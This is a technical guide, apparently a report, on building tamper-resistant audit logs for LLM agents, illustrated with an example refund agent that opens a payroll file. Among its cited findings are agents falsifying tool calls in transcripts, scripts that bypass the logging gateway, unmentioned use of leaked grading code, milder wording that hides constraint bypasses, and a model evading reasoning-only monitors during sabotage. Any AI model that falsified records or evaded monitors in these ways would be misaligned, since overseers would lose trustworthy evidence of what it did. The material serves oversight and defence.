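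The field should record why the call is necessary rather than the model's complete reasoning, which Anthropic's newer models may refuse to provide. At 40 tokens per rationale, the refund agent would write 80,000 extra tokens a day, adding $1.60 if output tokens cost $20 per million. The main gap is in tools that the provider defines and runs, such as Anthropic's web search, because the shop can't simply add an argument to them. For these calls, it has to rely on summaries and progress updates.

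### From reasoning to call, step by step

The recorded reasoning is useful only if an investigator can tell which call it belongs to. The harness can establish the link as follows:

1. Before each request to the model, it assigns a session number and a step number, and saves a list of everything in the input.
2. When the response is complete, it saves the parts in their original order and gives each passage of reasoning a number. It stores the provider's own identifiers as well. The order matters because, for example, Claude's progress updates come immediately before the calls they introduce.
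3. It writes a record for each requested call, containing a call number, the number of the reasoning passage that preceded it, and the stated rationale.
4. It waits for the log to confirm that it has saved these records, and only then executes the calls.
5. It writes each result as a new record under the same call number.

Waiting for confirmation prevents a crash during the call from leaving an action without its reason. It also shows that the result of the call did not influence the reason. The wrapper in AlSayyad and colleagues' AgentTrace instead looks for marked reasoning only after a function has returned its output. This is fine when the function only queries the model, because the tool has not yet run. But if the function also runs the tool, the wrapper logs the reasoning after the action, and if the function fails, the wrapper logs the error but no reasoning.

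**Parallel calls.** A model can request several calls in one response. Suppose that at step 12 the refund agent had asked to read an invoice folder, an order table and the payroll file, all after one passage of reasoning. The harness should store the passage once and link all three records to it, noting each call's position in the response. Google's *Thought signatures* shows how a logger could mistakenly link the passage to only one call. When Gemini makes parallel calls, it attaches the encrypted signature only to the first, so a logger that looked for a signature on each call would treat the payroll read, which came third, as a call without reasoning. The shared passage may also explain only one of the calls, which is another advantage of requiring a rationale for each.

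Calls made in sequence can also lack new reasoning. The harness should then record "none returned" for the call. It can add a pointer to the last reasoning passage if the record clearly marks that passage as coming from an earlier step.

**Sub-agents.** When the refund agent delegates work to another agent, the harness should label every record the sub-agent produces with the original session number and the number of the call that started the sub-agent. The harness should pass these numbers itself rather than ask the model to repeat them in its instructions, since a model can miscopy or omit them. A sub-agent may truthfully give no reason beyond "The task asks for this file," and the investigator then needs the link to find out why the refund agent set the task. If another company runs the sub-agent, the two companies have to exchange and store each other's identifiers.

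**Missing reasoning.** Like the approval field, the reasoning field needs explicit values for when there is no text, such as "encrypted only", "withheld by provider", "none produced" and "unexpectedly missing". AgentTrace passes a model's output through unchanged when it finds no marked reasoning, so a team using it with a hosted model would have to add these values itself.

Reasoning can also stay in the log after compaction, the shortening of a long conversation, removes it from the model's input. Suppose the model wrote at step 4 that payroll files were outside its task, compaction removed this passage at step 9, and the model opened a payroll file at step 12. An investigator who found the passage in the log might conclude that the model had knowingly ignored it. To prevent this, the harness's log entry for the compaction should list the numbers of the passages it removed.

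Providers also sometimes drop old reasoning. OpenAI reports these removals in the response, with a code for the cause, and the harness should save this report. The causes include switching to a different model family and, from GPT-6.2 onwards, changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic drops earlier reasoning without an error when a new model cannot read it, so the harness's own record of the model switch may be the only sign that reasoning was dropped.

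### Storing the model's input

A reason such as "Looking for a missing invoice" is a claim about what the model had read. To check it, an investigator needs the ticket and the result of the order lookup as they were at the time. Reasoning also tends to refer to other text the model had in front of it. For example, an investigator can't interpret "I'll open the second result" without the list of results.

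The harness should save the model's settings and its whole input, including any retrieved documents and earlier reasoning. It should save the text of each document rather than just a link, because someone may later edit the page. tianpan.co gives the example of a refund policy that changes a quarter after the agent's decision, when the record must still show which clause applied at the time. The harness should store the text as the model received it, which may differ from what the tool returned. For example, if the harness cut a long document after 10,000 characters, an instruction planted further down could not have caused the call.

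Saving a complete copy of the input at every step would be wasteful, because each input repeats most of the previous one. If a session has $n$ steps and each adds $b$ bytes, full copies take

$$b + 2b + \dots + nb = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,b$$

whereas storing each item once takes only $nb$. For a session of 300 steps, full copies need about 150 times as much space. The harness can therefore save each item once and record, for every step, the ordered list of items that made up the input. That is enough to rebuild it exactly, apart from anything that only the provider can read.

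Some ways of using a model make this harder. OpenAI and Google can keep the conversation on their servers, so that the harness sends only the new message and an identifier for the rest. A log of those requests would contain only fragments, so the shop should save every item as it arrives. OpenAI also lets developers choose whether the model can draw on reasoning from earlier turns, and the response includes the setting that applied. Google allows developers to add function calls that the model never generated, using a placeholder signature, but discourages it. If the harness does this, it should label the added calls, because an investigator might otherwise blame the model for them.

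If the shop masks a customer's address in the middle of a live conversation, Anthropic's newest models may reject the next request, and OpenAI's may lose their earlier reasoning, because both providers check whether the preceding text has changed. To avoid this, the shop can mask the address before the model first receives it, or mask only the copy in the log. If it masks only the log, the log should show where it differs from what the model read.

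The same input can produce different output, because models generate text partly at random. Developers sometimes reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting, but current Claude models allow only the default value. An investigator who reruns step 12 and gets no payroll read has therefore not shown that the log is wrong. She would have to rerun it many times to see how often the read occurs. On a hosted model, she would also need the encrypted reasoning from the earlier steps, which was part of the model's input.

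## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and lawful

An investigator who checks the refund agent's reason against the log assumes that the log contains every call and that nobody has changed it. Both conditions depend first on where the shop's software writes the log, because an agent that can run code may be able to access the same location.

### Where to write the record

In the simplest setup, one program contains the harness, the tools and the logging code, and everything runs under one account on one machine. If the refund agent has a tool for running short scripts, which it uses to convert currencies, those scripts have the same permissions as the logging code and could change the log files, the logging function or the key that signs the records. A script that clears old files to free disk space could also delete the log by accident.

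The alternatives are a harness that runs apart from the tools, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the systems that receive the calls.

| Recording point | What it records | What it misses | What an agent with code execution could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the tools | reasoning, requested calls, results | requests by other programs that a script starts | log files, logging code, signing keys |
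| Separate harness | input, reasoning, requested calls, returned results | what a script does while it runs | nothing directly, if scripts run in a closed-off environment (a sandbox) |
| Gateway | arguments, policy decision and result of each call sent through it | reasoning, unless the harness passes it on; calls by other routes | not the log itself, but perhaps a route around the gateway |
| Called system | every request that arrives, by any route | reasoning, the ticket, calls stopped earlier | the logging settings, if the agent's credentials allow changes to them |

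If a script read the payroll bucket directly, using credentials it found on the machine, the harness would record only the script's text and the fact that the agent ran it. The gateway would have no record, but the bucket's own log would show the read. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that security checks that confine processes and resource accesses cover routes that checks on tool calls may not observe.

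*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, places a gateway between the agents and all their tool servers. The gateway logs every call with the policy decision and an identifier that links the call to other logs. It also keeps a hash of each tool's description from the time of approval, which would expose any later change. For such a gateway to log every call, the shop has to keep agents from bypassing it. The shop can do this by giving the storage credentials only to the gateway and blocking the sandbox from connecting to anything else.

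Logging can also happen in the kernel, the core of the operating system, below any program that an agent would normally start. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that logs Model Context Protocol calls this way and reports that writing each audit record takes 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, the delay from logging is no reason to keep the log where the agent could tamper with it.

After a hacking incident in July 2026, staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of them, though all the cases they saw were small in scale (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A transcript therefore cannot be the only evidence of what an agent did if the agent can tamper with the system that produces it.

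For the shop, a harness outside the sandbox should therefore save the reasoning and the requested call as they arrive from the model's provider, before any tool runs. The gateway should save the decision and the result. Both should send their records to a store using credentials that let them add entries but not change or delete any. The bucket's log belongs in a separate account that neither the harness nor the gateway can administer.

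Even then, the harness can only record the result it receives, which may be false. The investigator should treat an important result as confirmed only if the called system's log agrees with it.

Sharif's draft logging format has a similar rule. It rates agents on five levels according to how well others can verify their identity. At the two lowest levels, an agent may write its own records, and the session's first record should declare this. At higher levels, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key.

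### Recording before execution

A log entry written before a call runs can prove that a check preceded the call. Sharif's draft therefore requires every record to include whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft calls for two records of any action that changes something outside the agent, one of the authorisation and one of the outcome.

Nian and colleagues base their claim that this is practical on tests of Aegis, the tool that adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe how it works:

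1. A small piece of code changes the software library through which the agent contacts the model. When the model requests a tool call, this code pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway.
2. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and treats the call as suspicious if it has to stop before the end.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input, and then with the operator's own policies.
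4. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
5. It records the decision in a signed log in which each entry depends on the previous one.

In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the delay was below 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and below 23.1 for 99%. At the median delay, the refund agent's 2,000 daily accesses would take about 17 seconds longer in total. (A chart in the same paper gives slightly different delays, including a median of 8.1 milliseconds.) A gateway in another data centre would add network time, and calls that need approval take far longer because the agent waits up to five minutes for a person.

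Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had assembled. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries containing "or" conditions. The payroll read would probably pass the built-in patterns, since an ordinary file name contains no attack. The shop would need its own policy to block the read, but would have a record of it either way.

The code in the first step runs inside the agent's program. Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the software it has modified, so a script that contacts the bucket directly would escape both the check and the log.

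### Hash chains and witnesses

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove or reorder old ones. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the refund agent searches storage, reads the payroll file and then emails the customer. With invented fingerprints, shortened from the usual 64 characters to four, the chain looks like this:

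| Record | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | searched storage for "export" | $h_1 = H(h_0, r_1)$ = 4c1e |
| $r_2$ | read the payroll export | $h_2 = H(h_1, r_2)$ = a97b |
| $r_3$ | emailed the customer | $h_3 = H(h_2, r_3)$ = 08d2 |

Suppose someone changes $r_2$ to name an invoice file. A verifier who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 5f30, which doesn't match the stored a97b. If the person also replaces a97b with 5f30, the mismatch moves to the third record, because $H$(5f30, $r_3$) is not 08d2. To hide the edit, they must recalculate every fingerprint from the change to the end of the log.

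Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can delete $r_2$ and calculate a new fingerprint for the email, $H(h_1, r_3)$ = 71c9. The resulting chain has two records and passes every check. It is identical to the chain the shop would have if the harness had never recorded the payroll read. An auditor who has only the chain can't tell whether the agent took just two actions, someone deleted a record, or the harness failed to record an action.

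The higher levels of the scale don't replace the lower ones. An ordinary database with a hash chain can give weaker protection than an append-only store without one, because an administrator can rebuild the chain. Signatures help only if the person rewriting the log lacks the signing key.

The shop makes rebuilding much harder by regularly sending the latest fingerprint and the number of records to an outside witness with no control over the log, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The witness can't learn anything about the customers from the fingerprint. Suppose the witness received "08d2, three records" at 10:45. If the log later has only two records up to that time, ending in 71c9, it must have changed.

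The interval between messages determines how much someone could still rewrite unnoticed. Sharif estimates that a request to a timestamping service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends covering several records with one request. If the shop sent a request every five minutes, it would send 288 a day, and the refund agent would make about seven accesses between requests. The payroll read was at 10:42, so someone would have had three minutes, until the 10:45 request, to remove it without leaving evidence.

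A witness cannot detect that the harness left out a record or wrote a false one. Deleting the last records of a session leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record that gives the number of records. Because each session has its own chain, someone could delete a whole session without breaking another chain. The shop can counter this by also sending the witness a list of sessions.

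Logs also need to be signed promptly. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later covers only the period after signing. If the shop signs its September log in October, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether anyone changed it before.

### Testing the log for gaps

Since a hash chain doesn't reveal missing records, the shop has to look for them with information from outside the log. One way is to perform a set of actions it already knows and see how many appear. Nian and colleagues define two measures that suit this test. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any record:

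$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|S_{\text{cov}}|}{|S_{\text{rel}}|}$$

where $S_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of relevant actions and $S_{\text{cov}}$ the set of those with at least one recoverable field. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields that an auditor can recover, counting only the recorded actions:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\text{cov}}|}\sum_{s_i \in S_{\text{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\text{obs}}(s_i) \cap \widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})|}{|F_{\text{obs}}(s_i)|}$$

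$F_{\text{obs}}(s_i)$ is the set of fields needed to reconstruct the effect of action $s_i$, and $\widehat{F}(s_i;\mathcal{L})$ is the set of fields an auditor can recover from the log.

For the test, the shop replaces the model with a script that requests 200 prepared calls in a copy of the real system. Each call has a unique file name or order number, so that its record is easy to find. The list should include awkward cases such as refused requests and reads from within a script. The shop decides that each action needs eight fields and finds the following (invented) results:

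| Action | Performed | Recorded | Fields recovered per recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 100 | 100 | 8 of 8 |
| Database queries | 50 | 50 | 6 of 8 |
| Refunds | 20 | 20 | 8 of 8 |
| Refused requests | 15 | 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Reads from within a script | 15 | 0 | none |

The coverage rate is 182/200, or 91%. The recorded actions should have 182 × 8 = 1,456 fields, and the auditor recovers 800 + 300 + 160 + 48 = 1,308, so the fidelity is 89.8%. All 200 actions together require 1,600 fields, and the log contains 1,308 of them, or about 82%.

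These averages hide the most serious result, which is that scripts leave no record of their reads, so the shop should report each kind of action separately. Nian and colleagues leave each operator to decide what score is good enough. Even a perfect score would not prove that the log is complete. If the 200 actions were a random sample of the agent's work and the log contained all of them, the log could still plausibly be missing up to about 1.5% of actions, or 30 of the refund agent's accesses a day.

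The second check uses real work. Every day, the shop compares its audit trail with the logs of the systems that the agent called, matching entries by the service's request number. On one day the result might be:

| Storage requests | Number |
|---|---|
| In both logs | 1,203 |
| Only in the bucket's log | 11 |
| Only in the audit trail | 6 |

The trail contains 1,203 of the 1,214 entries in the bucket's log, or 99.1%. Of the other 11, perhaps seven are automatic retries by the storage software, which turned one tool call into two requests, and three come from a backup job that uses the agent's role. If the last is a read of the payroll bucket, someone needs to find out which program made it. Of the six entries found only in the trail, some may be requests that never reached the bucket, and others may match log entries that arrive late. If a recorded success still has no matching request after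 a day, it should also be investigated, because the result may be false.

Wijk and colleagues used a similar check. They took 100 random messages that agents had posted on a shared message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that many transcripts were missing small parts. The check works because the messages existed outside the transcripts, so they could reveal actions the transcripts had missed.

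### What can be recovered when logs are missing

If the shop finds a gap in its record, the best replacement is usually the log of the system the agent called. Sometimes only the agents' output survives, for instance because someone copied it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can still tell which of several agents wrote which part.

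The method has to be in place before the agents write anything. Each agent has a secret key, which slightly changes the probability of each token as the agent writes. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, calculates how well each key fits, and marks a boundary where the best-fitting key changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text assigned less than a third of the tokens correctly.

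In a harder test, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure. They used three ways of analysing the transcripts:

| Transcript | Responsible agent found | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| Names removed, no hidden signal | 0% to 4.2% | 3.2% to 10.3% |
| Names removed, with the signal | 21.5% to 24.5% | 4.5% to 14.7% |
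| Intact, with the signal | 33.1% to 54.2% | 10.5% to 23.5% |

The signal recovers a useful part of the lost information about who was responsible, but much less about which step went wrong. Heavy rewriting weakens it, and the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Using it also requires control over how the model chooses tokens, which customers of hosted models normally lack.

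In the payroll case, the method could help show that the refund agent wrote an email containing salaries. It could not show which file the agent opened or whether a manager approved. As Nian and colleagues note, no later analysis can restore a field that left no trace.

### Secrets and personal data

A complete log brings together information that the shop otherwise keeps apart, such as customers' addresses, payroll data and agents' credentials. Secrets may appear in the model's reasoning as well as in the tool arguments, for example if the model has just read a settings file that contains a password.

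The most reliable way to protect credentials is to keep them away from the model. If the gateway adds the storage credential after the model requests the call, the credential appears in neither the arguments nor the reasoning. To catch other secrets, the harness can search each record for the exact values in the shop's password store before saving it. This works better than searching for text that looks like a password, though it misses secrets the shop doesn't know about, such as a customer's password in a ticket. The harness should replace each secret with a fixed label, such as "credential 14", so that an investigator can still see where the agent used it. If a secret reaches the log anyway, the shop should change the secret, because deleting the entry doesn't stop someone who has already copied it.

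Personal data in reasoning is harder to control, since the model can write anything there. The refund agent might infer from a ticket that the customer is ill, and note this in its reasoning without using it in any call. A filter for names and card numbers would miss that note. Sharif's draft allows only a hash of the reasoning, as it does for arguments and results, but an investigator couldn't read the reasoning from a hash. The shop should treat all reasoning as sensitive and keep it in the restricted store with the full results. Short stated rationales can stay in the main record if the tool's instructions tell the model to use order numbers and leave out personal details, and someone checks a sample of them.

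Deleting personal data can break the hash chain. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a customer can ask a company to erase her data, although the company may keep what it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. If her data is part of a chained record, removing it changes the record's hash. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a "tombstone" that states the reason for the deletion and preserves the original hash, so that a verifier can accept the break.

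Someone who wanted to hide the payroll read could replace its record with a tombstone and claim that a customer had requested the deletion. The original signature can't expose the false claim, because the content it covers no longer exists. The shop should therefore require a second person to approve each deletion and record the approval as a new entry in the chain.

Chaining only the main records can avoid most tombstones. These records contain hashes of the sensitive texts but not the texts themselves, so deleting a text from the restricted store leaves the chain intact. Someone could guess a short text from its hash, so the harness should add a long random number to each text before hashing it, store the number with the text, and delete both together.

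Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. They mention redaction and restricted access as possible answers but do not establish which methods preserve enough detail for an audit. The shop has to decide this for each field, and a reasonable test is whether the field is used to check a written rule.

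### Access and retention

The people who run the agent need to search its log but should not be able to change it. Sharif recommends keeping two copies. The operator controls a searchable copy for daily work, and a compliance team or outside auditor controls an append-only copy. The two parties compare the copies hourly or daily and treat a difference as a sign of tampering or data loss.

Access to the restricted store should be narrower. A reviewer who receives the alert about the payroll bucket can usually begin with the file's name, column headings and number of rows. Opening the full result would show her the salaries of 310 colleagues, so the shop should require her to give a reason and record that she opened it. The agent should have no access to the log, because the log contains data about customers other than the one the agent is serving.

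How long to keep the log depends mainly on how late the shop might discover an incident. If it deletes full results after 30 days and learns of the payroll read after 60, the main record will still show which file the agent opened, but the investigator may not be able to see what the agent received. But keeping full results longer also leaves more personal data that someone could steal. The shop might keep the main records for a year, full results for 90 days, and reasoning for a period in between. When someone opens an investigation, the shop should suspend deletion for the sessions concerned. Sharif's draft proposes at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, but these periods are not legal requirements.

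### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 has specific logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems that are part of products such as medical devices. Three articles divide up the logging duties:

| Article | Who it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
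| 19 | providers, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name | They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. |
| 26 | deployers, who use the system in their work | They must monitor the system and keep the logs under their control, also for at least six months. |

Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. Under Article 12, the logs must record events that help to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and that support monitoring after its release. Article 12 does not mention hash chains, the model's reasoning or alerts on new resources, so a company could probably comply with a much simpler log than the one described here.

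These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the listed purposes, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

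The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because handling refunds is not one of the listed purposes. That could change if the shop let the agent decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. If the shop built the agent itself, it would then probably count as both provider and deployer, and both retention duties would apply. If it bought the agent from another company, each company would have to keep the logs it controls, so their contract should settle who stores the reasoning and who can obtain it after an incident. The GDPR applies to personal data in the log whether or not the agent is high-risk.

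Sharif's draft needs correcting before a team uses it as a compliance checklist. It still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12. It also presents some details, such as the reference database used for a search, as general requirements, although the Act requires them only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

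## How far the recorded reasoning can be trusted

A well-protected log can show that the refund agent wrote "Looking for a missing invoice" before it opened the payroll export, but not that this was why it opened the export. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models leave out of their reasoning something that changed their answer. They have also found that an observer can often tell what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because reasoning that omits an influence on the answer can still contain enough to show what the model is doing.

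### Three questions about one sentence

Anyone who asks whether the agent's sentence is trustworthy may be asking any of the following:

- Did the text cause the action? If the harness had deleted the sentence before the model requested the call, would the agent still have opened the payroll file?
- Does the text mention whatever did cause the action, such as a search result or an instruction in the ticket?
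- Does the text help an observer to recognise or predict what the agent does?

Faithfulness concerns whether the recorded reasoning helped cause the action and whether it leaves out other causes, while monitorability concerns whether it helps a reviewer spot a problem. Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction to fetch the payroll file. The model writes that the file may list a missing invoice, and writing this makes it more likely to open the file. The text has then helped cause the read, but it omits the planted instruction. It may still be useful to a reviewer who finds that no invoice is missing, because a false reason is a warning sign.

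Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer. It can pass through the reasoning or go directly to the answer. If it goes directly, the reasoning may look plausible but still be misleading.

Evidence on one question doesn't settle the others, as two experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrate. In the first, models looked for security flaws in computer code. Suppressing a pattern in one model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random patterns were suppressed. This is modest evidence that the content of the reasoning was connected to the answer. But when a jury of three other models graded that model's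 analyses, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference solution, its grades were exactly right only 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

In the second experiment, models answered factual questions, some of which came with a hint from an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remains unverified.

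### Editing the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model's reasoning causes its answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question asks what share of an invented people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied these and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose a wrong one, so in this case the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

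Lanham and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote anything. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large one. They suspect that a more capable model can more often answer confidently without the reasoning.

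Two of the researchers' checks were reassuring. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply using the extra time to compute something it didn't write down. Rewording the reasoning hardly reduced accuracy, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden information that the model was using. But the checks were run on 2023 models that reasoned for about four sentences, and the researchers had no independent way to see what happened inside them.

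Opening a file that a search has just returned is an easy step, more like the science questions than the algebra. The refund agent might well have opened the payroll export regardless of the reasoning it wrote first. If the shop runs an open-weight model, it can check this by deleting the reasoning at step 12 and rerunning the step many times to see how often the agent still opens the file.

### Planting a hint

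According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always (a). This bias pushed models towards wrong answers on new questions, and the models frequently wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. Lanham and colleagues note that the explanations didn't refer to the biased examples.

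Later versions of the test plant a single hint:

1. The researchers ask the model a question and keep it if the model gets it wrong.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to an answer. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), or a piece of grading code that accepts only A.
3. If the model now gives the hinted answer, they assume that it used the hint.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and count it as unfaithful if it doesn't.

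Anthropic used this design for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The results for Claude 3.7 varied greatly with the kind of hint. The model mentioned the professor's opinion in about 60% of the cases where it seemed to have used it, but never mentioned the grading code. These figures come from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, which repeated the experiment and got the same results within the margin of error. The difference is worrying because using leaked grading code is a kind of cheating, which is what an investigator would most want to read about.

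The third step of the test is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time by guessing. METR gave Claude 3.7 the same 198 questions twice with no hints. Of the 52 it first got wrong, it got 16 (about 31%) right on the second attempt. If a model guesses correctly when a hint is present, the hint didn't cause the answer, so the reasoning can't mention it as a cause. Anthropic's follow-up work corrected for guessing among all the options, but METR points out that a model may rule out one or two of them before guessing.

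Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the fourth step, arguing that the test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since a short text can never contain everything that happened inside the model. Many of the texts that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the shop much, because if the ticket contains a planted instruction, the investigator needs a reason that mentions it.

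*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints or biasing instructions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

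### When a model needs its reasoning

METR draws a more hopeful conclusion from its own version of the hint test. It suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model that has to work out a hint will probably write out its reasoning there, but it doesn't need to write about a hint it can use instantly. The original test included only hints that models could use instantly.

METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One of the harder hints gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the hints with math problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical, and kept only problems that the model had failed ten times. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, and measured how well each model could solve a hint without reasoning.

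Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed its reasoning to use the hint, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model passes if it writes out the calculation but gives a false account of where the numbers came from. By the stricter standard, the models were unreliable even on complex hints.

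METR then gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without the hint, and asked it to judge whether the first model had used one. This detector identified 99.3% of the runs with a hint and correctly judged that 96.2% of those without had not used one. It identified about 99% even for the easiest hints, which the reasoning often failed to mention. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore still show that a model used a hint. For example, a model that suddenly produces the answer to a very hard problem has clearly not solved it.

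The test conditions favoured the detector. METR told the models to use the hints because they often ignored them otherwise, and the resulting reasoning was sometimes odd enough to be easy to spot. The runs with and without hints also came from different kinds of prompt. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing and failed to fool the detector, but METR says that training might succeed.

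This should reassure the shop less about simple misbehaviour than about misbehaviour that takes planning. If the refund agent had planned to copy salaries in small pieces across several customer emails, it would probably have had to work out the plan in its reasoning, but it could open one file without a plan. METR warns that simple behaviour, such as taking someone's ethnicity into account when reading a CV, may be undetectable in the reasoning. The payroll read is also fairly simple, so the innocent reason recorded for it could be incomplete even if METR is right.

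### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests that measure monitorability directly. One model performs a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its current flagship model, describes three kinds of test:

- The researchers change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
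- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps it took.
- The model's output has a property that a program can check, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) with the share of negative cases that it clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

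$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work. In general, monitors do better when the model reasons for longer, and those that can read the reasoning do substantially better than those that see only the model's actions.

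Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of three comparisons:

| What the monitor can see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at longer ones |
| Actions and outputs only | higher |
| Both | lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI calls the drop in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning substantial. Most of it comes from shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. In two of the test environments, the gap remained even when the reasoning was of equal length. There, a change the researchers made shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained a rationale that seemed independent of the change. Astra also used milder language than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a coding task, Sol wrote that it was bypassing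 a constraint, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code cleanup. In the payroll case, the milder wording would be "checking the monthly export" instead of "opening a file outside my task".

Shorter reasoning doesn't always have this effect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a 2026 study, found that training models to reason more briefly mostly preserved monitorability but mostly reduced faithfulness. Some methods cut the text by 40% to 65% with no loss of faithfulness. The effect probably depends on which parts of its reasoning the model stops writing.

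Astra is also much better at shaping its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to follow certain instructions while reasoning, such as avoiding particular words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that were given only its reasoning. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was also given its actions. OpenAI's regular monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

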